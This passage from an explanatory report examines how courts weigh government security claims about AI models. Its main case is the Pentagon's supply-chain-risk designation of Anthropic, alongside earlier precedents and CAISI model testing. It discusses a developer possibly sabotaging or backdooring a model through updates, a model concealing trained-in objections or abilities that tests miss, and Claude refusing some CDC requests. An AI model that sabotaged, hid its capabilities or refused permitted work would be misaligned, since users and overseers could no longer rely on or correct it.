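CAISI has much less control over publication. After the reported order of June 2026 to stop publishing, it still released its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If the government lets CAISI publish assessments of foreign models but not of American ones, such as its tests of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, readers can't tell whether American models have the same faults. Even Senator Budd (2026), who defends the centre, values it partly for its use in competition with China,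 and his June letter to the White House praised its research for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". He also noted that an executive order of 2 June had told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capability. Because that process is classified, outsiders won't be able to repeat the tests.

Commercial and security aims also appear together in Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists "Build the American Alternative" as the first group of recommendations in a joint report on Chinese models from November 2026. The report also finds that the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave. A year earlier, Lutnick had treated DeepSeek's poor performance as proof of danger. Both can be right, since poor protection puts a model's users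 at risk and greater capability makes it more dangerous to the people it is used against. But when officials cite both strength and weakness as evidence of danger, a reviewer should ask them what test result would have reassured them.

A CAISI finding deserves the most weight when outsiders can repeat the test, when CAISI also ran it on comparable American models, and when a tester with different interests got a similar result. The jailbreak and cyber findings come closest to meeting all three conditions. The 2025 hijacking figures are good evidence about the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested, and a company choosing a model for an email agent could reasonably have acted on them, but they don't support conclusions about Chinese models in general, as became clear with GLM-5.2 within a year.

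## How much courts defer to governments on national security

A court that cannot test an AI model itself must decide how far to accept the government's judgment of it. Most of the precedents concern people, companies and apps, and whether they apply to AI models depends on why the judges deferred.

### Why judges defer

The usual starting point in U.S. law is the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a security clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal possession of a gun, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. He lost his job as a result and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals against dismissal. The courts had to decide whether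 the board could examine the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance. The Supreme Court held that it could not, without deciding whether Egan was a danger.

Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that outsiders without the necessary expertise cannot reasonably review a prediction about whether somebody might one day give away secrets, or decide how large a margin of error is acceptable. He thought the official who has to answer for a leak should therefore have the final say. He also relied on the President's constitutional role as commander in chief. Governments commonly add that they may hold secret evidence that a court cannot safely discuss, and that elected leaders, unlike judges, answer to voters for their mistakes.

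Officials often cite *Egan* for more than it decided. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, points out that the dispute was originally about what Congress had intended in a statute. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2009), Fisher traced the case through more than 180 later decisions and found that people had often misunderstood it. Justice Blackmun's opinion said that courts usually defer on national security unless Congress provides otherwise. The Navy had also told Egan its reasons in advance and let him reply, which is more than the Pentagon did for some of the companies it later listed as threats.

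### Which of these reasons apply to an AI model

The argument that courts should defer to officials because security judgments are predictions is weak when the question is what a model can do, because testers can run the model repeatedly and count how often it succeeds. The Navy could not repeatedly test whether Egan would give away secret documents. The argument is stronger when an official forecasts what a hostile state will do with the model.

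Expertise is a good reason to defer only if the people who have it took part in the decision. A court can reasonably trust a laboratory that tested the model, but it has little reason to trust a minister who never consulted the laboratory. In Egan's case, the Navy knew more about its own secrets than the board did. With a frontier model, the developer suing the government may know the most.

Secrecy seldom matters to claims about what a model can do. There are exceptions, such as tests of whether a model knows how to build a nuclear weapon, where the correct answers are themselves secret. Secrecy matters more to claims about who wants to misuse the model. A government's accountability to voters is a reason to defer to it on how much risk the country should accept, but not on what a test found.

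### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires American courts to set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, a judge checks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and rationally connected the facts it found to its decision, not whether it made the best choice. The agency must support its findings of fact with "substantial evidence", which means only as much evidence as a reasonable person might accept as adequate.

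Suppose a department restricts a model because it believes the model can design viruses. If the only test in its file shows that the model can't, the court should set the restriction aside. If the file contains two sound tests with opposite results, and the department explains why it trusts the one showing that the model can, the court should uphold the restriction even if the judge would have trusted the other. This kind of review covers agencies but not the President, and Congress can exempt particular decisions from it.

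The best-known security case that a government lost in this way concerns Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker. In January 2021 the Department of Defense listed it as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from holding its shares. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the department's evidence was a two-page memo. It relied on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI, which the department considered essential to modern military operations, and on a state award naming its chief executive an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". Over 500 entrepreneurs had received that award since 2004, including the heads of an infant-formula company and a chili-sauce brand.

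The judge accepted that security cases call for heightened deference, but he still suspended the designation. The department had misquoted the statute, had not explained how the two facts met its criteria, and lacked substantial evidence. He was also troubled that the department's reasoning would let it list any Chinese company whose technology had military uses. The same concern applies to AI. Almost any capable model has military uses, so their existence cannot distinguish a dangerous developer from a harmless one. The department agreed to drop the designation two months after the ruling.

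Xiaomi won because the evidence against it was unusually poor, but slightly better evidence can be enough for the government to win. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (August 2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld a finding against the Chinese drone maker DJI that relied heavily on a news article. The article reported that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 technology centres, and that such centres receive subsidies and tax breaks. The Pentagon inferred that DJI was receiving this help. DJI's lawyers said it never had, but the judges held that a lawyer's assertion did not outweigh the article.

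The same judges refused to uphold a second finding, that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation in the public version of its report, and the lower court had filled the gap with arguments from government lawyers and details from elsewhere in the report. A court can accept a thin reason for an agency's decision, but it may consider only the reasons the agency itself gave, not those its lawyers supplied afterwards. The lower court may now read the secret version and decide again.

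In Xiaomi's case the judge also had to decide what the statute meant by "affiliated" with the Chinese military. The department thought a common purpose was enough, but the judge required effective control, or common ownership or control. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts have had to settle all such questions for themselves. For the previous forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

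*Loper Bright* kept the deference that agencies get on facts and policy, and the justices recognised that Congress can expressly leave some decisions to an agency's discretion. If a statute covers "cyber weapons", for example, a court now decides for itself whether a general-purpose chatbot can be one, but still defers to the agency on how well the chatbot writes attack code. This is an odd result for AI, because outsiders can check a model's capabilities more easily than any other part of a security claim.

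### Forecasts about an adversary

Courts also defer to forecasts. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would shut TikTok out of the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of the American operation. The government mainly argued that China could use ByteDance to obtain data on 170 million American users. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland*.

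TikTok hardly disputed how much data it collected. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China had better ways to gather intelligence. The justices answered that courts owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions, and that it was reasonable to infer that China might demand the data. They relied on Chinese laws that can force companies to hand over data, and on China's long effort to collect data about Americans. The government did not have to show that China had ever used TikTok to collect such data.

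A government that restricts a model because it cannot rule out a danger could hope for similar treatment, since "might", like "cannot rule out", sets no minimum probability. But TikTok's case was unusually favourable to the government. Large majorities in both chambers of Congress had voted for the law (352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate), and a single official who restricts a model would not have that support. TikTok had also largely conceded what the app could collect, whereas a developer may well dispute what its model can do. The justices ruled a week after hearing argument and stressed that their decision was narrow.

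### Notice and secret evidence

Courts normally look only at the agency's file, so a company's best chance to dispute a threat assessment comes before the agency decides. American courts have gradually required agencies to provide that chance. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to give up four wind-farm projects after the committee that screens foreign investments (CFIUS) found that the purchase threatened national security. According to the summary in Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), the appeals court in Washington held that the government should have given Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. The court did not decide whether the threat was real.

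In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied the same rule to the Pentagon's current list of "Chinese military companies". Hesai makes laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. The listing barred it from some government contracts and damaged its reputation. Earlier that month, a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had compared such a listing to a scarlet letter in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

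A lower court had ruled against Hesai because the company had not shown that a chance to reply would have made a difference. The appeals judges disagreed, because the Pentagon had added new reasons and evidence when it listed Hesai a second time, and the company could not have answered evidence it had not seen.

The Pentagon argued that national security excused the lack of notice, since companies given notice might hide their links with China. The judges wanted a specific explanation of how Hesai could do this, as it was publicly traded and already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. They contrasted Hesai's case with an older one in which officials seized a yacht without warning because the owner could have moved or hidden it.

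An AI model could resemble either Hesai or the yacht. A developer that hears of a coming ban could publish the model's weights first, putting it beyond the government's reach. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and doesn't want to release it, giving a few days' notice is much less risky for the government, unless somebody is about to misuse the model.

Hesai's victory was limited because the judges left the company on the list while the Pentagon corrects its procedure, and the Pentagon had already listed it again in June 2026. DJI lost a similar claim four days before Hesai's ruling because its lawyers chose a different argument. They claimed the listing had largely shut DJI out of its business, which was implausible for the market leader, and they did not develop the argument about government contracts that succeeded for Hesai.

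The right to notice covers only unclassified evidence, and American judges have no settled way of handling the rest. Under a 2024 amendment, the Pentagon may show the secret evidence behind these listings to the judge alone. In TikTok's case, the justices set the classified evidence aside and relied on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, because a party normally has a right to see the evidence and try to disprove it. He suggested that Congress might look for a way to use classified evidence while preserving this right. Ignoring secret evidence is fair to the company, but the government might then lose a case because its strongest evidence is secret.

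### How European courts approach the problem

The Court of Justice of the European Union is stricter about facts. In *Kadi II* (2013) it reviewed an order freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as an associate of al-Qaida. The EU authorities had a summary of the UN's reasons but not the underlying evidence. The Court held that judges must check that such a decision has a sufficiently solid factual basis, so at least one reason sufficient to support it must be substantiated. The authority must establish its reasons, and if it withholds evidence even from the judges, they decide without it. The Court found that none of the allegations against Kadi justified the order.

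*Kadi II* applied a more demanding standard than the US Supreme Court did in TikTok's case. The two are not fully comparable, because *Kadi II* concerned what a man had allegedly done and the TikTok case concerned what a state might do. EU courts also tend to defer more to the Commission on complex technical assessments. Even so, a company that challenges an order from the EU AI Office could expect the judges to check whether the test results behind it were accurate and supported the conclusion.

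British judges distinguish the facts of a case from the assessment of danger. In *Rehman* (2001), the Home Secretary wanted to deport a Pakistani cleric whom he accused of helping a militant group active in Kashmir. A specialist tribunal found the allegations unproven. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the tribunal had demanded too much proof. The Home Secretary needed evidence for the facts behind his opinion, but he could consider all the material together and act on a risk without proving every suspicion. Writing shortly after the 11 September attacks, Lord Hoffmann added that decisions with such serious consequences need the legitimacy of democratic accountability.

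The UK Supreme Court reaffirmed this view in *Begum* (2021). Shamima Begum had left London at 15 to join Islamic State in Syria. The Home Secretary removed her British citizenship and refused to let her return to argue her appeal. The Court of Appeal ruled that she should be allowed to return, partly because it thought the authorities could manage any danger she posed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling because the Court of Appeal had replaced the Home Secretary's assessment with its own without supporting evidence.

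The tribunal in these cases can hear secret evidence in a closed session. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the evidence and argues for the excluded person, but normally cannot discuss the case with that person afterwards. This is better than the judge hearing only from the government's lawyers. In a dispute about a model, however, the special advocate would want to ask the developer's engineers whether the testers had used the right version and set it up properly, and normally could not. A court could reduce this problem by disclosing the testers' method and withholding only the dangerous output.

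### Whether judges can test a government's motives

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the challengers argued that national security was a pretext for restricting entry from eight countries, most of which had Muslim majorities. They pointed to President Trump's campaign promise to keep Muslims out. The government claimed that the countries did not share enough information for officials to vet travellers. It relied on a worldwide review but did not release the 17-page report. Five of the nine justices upheld the restrictions after asking only whether they were plausibly related to the stated aim.

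A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's explanation for wanting to add a citizenship question to the census. Ross said the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but internal documents indicated that he had decided to add it first and looked for a reason afterwards. A majority found that his reason "seems to have been contrived", although it also held that the evidence before him could have justified the question. Ross had not made a security claim, which may explain the different result. But the justices also had records of how he reached his decision, whereas in the travel case they had little more than the government's own description of its review.

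Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, an essay from August 2026, proposes three questions to reconcile the two rulings:

1. Is the action an operational judgment or a legal sanction? Officials who stop using a model in military systems are making an operational judgment. If they press other companies not to deal with its developer, they are imposing a sanction.
2. Does the security reason fit the consequence? A power that Congress created to prevent sabotage should not support a penalty that goes well beyond that risk.
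3. Does the record support the stated reason or contradict it?

Under the essay's approach, courts would continue to defer heavily to operational judgments, but they would not give a sanction extra deference merely because officials had invoked security. The essay's main example is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held unlawful on 27 August in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

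The distinction in the first question works well for that example, but many measures against AI models fall between the two categories. A rule about who may buy a model does not concern the government's own tools and need not be a punishment. The travel restrictions are also hard to classify. They went far beyond a choice of military equipment, and the President's statements cast doubt on the stated reason, so the three questions might have produced the opposite result. Lower courts could not adopt the proposal in a similar case without departing from the Supreme Court's decision.

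Critics of pretext review object that judges cannot competently test motives in security matters. The U.S. Supreme Court said in Egan's case that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on military and security judgments. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in his dissent in the census case that political opponents can always accuse the government of bad faith. The real reason for a decision may also be secret, which can make an honest official appear to be hiding an improper motive.

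Just Security answers that judges need not determine officials' private motives. They would compare the stated reason with the record, as they do in other cases, and would still leave decisions about access to classified information to the executive. Without such a check, officials could turn any political dispute into a security matter by calling it one. This answer works well where the record plainly contradicts the official, but it helps less where an official dislikes a company and also has sound evidence that its model is dangerous.

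The U.S. government defended its TikTok law before the Supreme Court both as a way to stop China from collecting Americans' data and as a way to stop it from manipulating what users see. Preventing manipulation may be an impermissible reason to restrict speech, so the justices asked whether Congress would have passed the law to protect data alone, and concluded that it would. A judge reviewing a restriction on an AI model could similarly ask whether the official would have restricted any other company whose model produced the same test results. That question is easier to answer for AI models than for most security threats, because the government can run the same test on rival models.

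However, a developer cannot count on a judge asking why the government treated similar companies differently. DJI complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen or Nissan, although they allegedly had the same Chinese recognition and also made products with military uses. The D.C. Circuit replied that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before it listed one.

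## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers. The security claim concerned the company itself rather than misuse of its models by others. The Pentagon issued designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a judge in California found that the evidence did not support the claim. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on largely the same facts.

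### The dispute over two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her August order, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

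Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. The Pentagon thought that the law, rather than a supplier, should limit military operations. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the same term the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept.

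On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to treat it as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from buying Claude subscriptions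 even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the company received the letter the next day. The Pentagon then gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What section 3252 requires

The California case concerned section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or subvert it in some other way, in order to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. Before the Secretary excludes a supplier, he must:

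- consult procurement officials or other relevant officials
- determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available
- notify committees of Congress, telling them which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work.

The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. These steps replace the procedures that normally protect a contractor before the government bars it. Lin presumed that Congress left out those procedures because most of the intended targets were foreign enemies, who have no right to them. The power lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, but not out of other agencies or defence contractors' unrelated business.

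### The four-page memorandum

The Pentagon's whole rationale in the administrative record, the agency's file on its decision, was a four-page memorandum. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote it on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision.

Michael was also negotiating the contract with Amodei. He told the court that his office had taken over risk assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but the regulation still assigned them to the Under Secretary for Intelligence. A negotiator may know a supplier better than anyone else at the Pentagon, but he also has a stake in the dispute. An intelligence official who had not taken part could have checked whether a supplier that bargained hard was also a security threat.

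To justify excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon needed reason to think that the company could tamper with Claude, that it might want to, and that no milder measure would prevent this. On the first point, the memorandum warned of "backdoors" and claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but did not explain how. Anthropic's executives answered in sworn statements that an installed model does not change, and that the company cannot access it, alter it, switch it off or see what the military asks it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

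These statements come from an interested party, but the Pentagon had Claude on its own systems and was well placed to contradict them. It had also audited Anthropic's technology for malicious intrusions, and it did not claim to have found any. Instead it changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

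The remaining fear was that Anthropic might one day deliver a sabotaged new version of Claude. This is harder to dismiss, but the government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether the company might want to do harm.

The memorandum's evidence of bad intent was thin. It accused Anthropic of demanding an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two restrictions if the Pentagon called to ask. The accusation had some basis, because a commander who needed an exception would have had to get the company's permission. But offering to relax a contractual restriction is far from sabotage. The memorandum also accused Anthropic's leaders of questioning the use of Claude in an operation. This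 turned out to be a remark by one unnamed executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

In court the government gave two more reasons for the designation. The first was that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. The second was a leaked message in which Amodei accused the Pentagon of lying. The article that published the message is dated 4 March, the day after the designation, so the message could not have been a reason for the decision.

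The record contained almost nothing on the third point. Hegseth's determination and six identical letters to committees of Congress repeated the statute's phrase about less intrusive measures without naming one. An obvious one was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### How the Pentagon had treated Anthropic before and after

The government's dealings with Anthropic were also hard to reconcile with the fear it described. The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The restrictions on surveillance and weapons were in force throughout. Lin found no sign in the record that anyone at the Pentagon had identified a supply-chain risk before 2 March.

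On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

Some of these facts are stronger evidence than others. Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, but a government can consistently believe that a product is essential and that its maker is unreliable. Depending on the product would make that unreliability more worrying. Clearances granted in 2025 are also weak evidence about a relationship that broke down in 2026. Michael's email is much harder to explain, since few officials would sign a new contract with a company they expected to sabotage its own product.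 The government might have replied that a deal would have removed the motive for sabotage, but its own lawyers had argued that the danger existed whatever the contract said.

### Where deference ran out

Lin granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the facts that mattered were not in dispute. The government argued that her review had to be "most deferential" because predicting supply-chain risks was its special expertise. She replied that even "maximum deference" could not help the government, because nothing in the record gave an articulable basis to suspect covert sabotage.

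Judicial deference lets an agency draw a debatable conclusion from its facts. The Pentagon cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its awkward questions and its public criticism of the department, but Lin could find no reasoning that led from those facts to sabotage. She read the statute as aimed at hidden acts, not an open refusal to sign a contract. If distrust of a stubborn supplier were enough for a designation, she wrote, the statute's limits on the Secretary would mean nothing.

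Lin also ruled for Anthropic on procedure. The government admitted errors but called them harmless. She answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information, and that nobody could know what Congress would have done if he had briefed it properly.

She also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, partly because the stated reasons looked like a pretext. On pretext, she relied on the Supreme Court's ruling in the census case. All but one of the documents supporting the designation dated from 2 or 3 March or came from the litigation. The exception was a vendor's preliminary report of 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, which contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

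The boycott of Anthropic by defence contractors was the easiest issue to decide. The government conceded that no statute allowed it, but asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. Lin declined because Hegseth had called the decision final and had never withdrawn it.

Two further grounds were constitutional. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its public statements substantially motivated the government's actions, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same without them. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. The timing gives this argument some support, because Hegseth tied his ultimatum to the contract terms two days before Amodei's public refusal.

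Lin pointed out that the dispute was already in the press by then and that the same restrictions had caused no alarm for two years. The memorandum had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his post. Her finding on motive is nevertheless more open to argument than her finding on the statute. The Pentagon would have lacked evidence of sabotage even if it had only wanted to punish a refusal to sign.

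Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because a customer does not tell other companies who they may do business with. She added that the government would have lost under the more lenient test too.

The last major ground was due process. Following the Hesai ruling on Chinese military companies, the judge held that Anthropic should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to respond before the designation. With notice, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about backdoors. The government could not cite secrecy as a reason for withholding the evidence, because it had filed the whole record publicly.

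Anthropic lost on its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only provisional steps. Lin's ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to use lawful means to stop buying Claude.

### The case for the Pentagon

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, responded to the ruling a day later. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case, so he is not neutral, but his argument is serious.

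An army cannot inspect a trained model the way it can take apart an engine, because nobody can read the model's billions of numbers as instructions. It can only test how the model behaves, and tests cover a small sample of the situations that arise in war. A model might pass them all and still refuse an order in circumstances the testers had not imagined. Lin relied on the fact that the government offered no evidence against its own testing regime. That was fair in a lawsuit, but a clean test result is limited evidence that a model contains nothing hidden, just as a failure to elicit a dangerous ability is limited evidence that the ability is absent.

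When inspection cannot settle a security question, a customer must rely partly on trust. A supplier that objects to certain lawful missions gives a commander a reason for doubt that other suppliers do not. If the commander waits for proof, it may arrive during a battle. A judge who reviews the decision months later faces none of these consequences and may demand evidence that nobody could have had in time.

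This is a good reason to buy from another supplier. It is a much weaker reason for a public label, a ban in civilian agencies or a boycott, none of which makes a military system more reliable. It may also favour the wrong suppliers, because a company that hides its objections and trains them into its model is more dangerous than one that states them during negotiations.

The Pentagon had one better reason to want a formal exclusion, which was that subcontractors might still build Claude into what they sold to the military even if the Pentagon stopped buying it directly. Lin noted that the memorandum never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to cover it. If the memorandum had explained why those rules were inadequate, she would have had a justification to defer to.

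### The parallel case in Washington

The second designation used section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged it directly in the D.C. Circuit, and on 8 April three judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case. In reasoning quoted by the radio station WFMD, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

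In refusing to halt the designation, the judges said little about whether Anthropic was dangerous. They were deciding which side should bear the risk of harm while the case continued. They accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), so they sped up the case. Their concern about the war has some force, since a court that wrongly suspends a sound security measure may not be able to undo the damage. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of imminent sabotage.

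At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said she could see no evidence of "maliciousness". Her two colleagues decided that they did not need such evidence, and on 25 September they upheld the designation over her dissent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that much of the decision depended on differences between the two statutes.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
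|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Ruling | Northern District of California, 27 August: unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

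Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that to "manipulate" a product does not require a bad motive. He considered it enough that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute. Henderson replied that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

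The majority's reading of the statute greatly reduced what the Pentagon had to prove. In this case too, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with an installed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that the company trains Claude and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited tasks Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Nobody disputes that Anthropic trains its models, so the weaknesses Lin found in the memorandum mattered much less.

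The two courts also described Anthropic's restrictions differently. The majority relied on the company's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Both descriptions can be accurate, because training gives Claude a general tendency to refuse some requests, while the ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was a contract term. But if Lin was right, the restrictions the majority cited may not have been the ones in dispute. Testing the military version of Claude on lawful surveillance and autonomous-weapons tasks would have shown what it refused, but neither court appears to have had such a test.

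Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so almost any of them could qualify as a risk under the majority's reading. Similarly broad reasoning by the Pentagon had troubled the judge in the Xiaomi case. The majority seems to answer that Anthropic combined built-in restrictions with an unresolved dispute over what the military could do, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear more restrictions of the same kind. This does distinguish Anthropic from its rivals, but it also means that a supplier can become a security risk by openly stating what it will not do.

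### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists Anthropic's arguments: that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice rules, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation.

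The third argument is weaker than it first looks. The majority excused the lack of notice because a chance to reply "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, although the same court had refused to presume this in Hesai's case five weeks earlier. But the majority's view follows from its reading of the statute. If Anthropic is a risk because it trains Claude and disagrees with the Pentagon, it could hardly have rebutted either fact.

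*Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials support a rehearing. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to deny one, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). Those statements concern what models can do and are not evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a customer.

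On 18 November, the government opposed the request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Lawyers who advise contractors, however, warn in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* that the government could now use the statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

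In California, Lin's permanent injunction was in force in mid-October, and National Law Review reported no further action in the case. The government had appealed against her preliminary order of March, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling blocks the President's government-wide ban and the broader boycott, so other agencies may use Claude and defence contractors may use it in their other work.

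## The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon had called Anthropic an untrustworthy supplier. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made a different security claim when it imposed export controls on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying they were too dangerous for foreigners to use. The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in public use. The government published none of its evidence at the time.

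### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, blocks most hacking requests, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few Project Glasswing partners.

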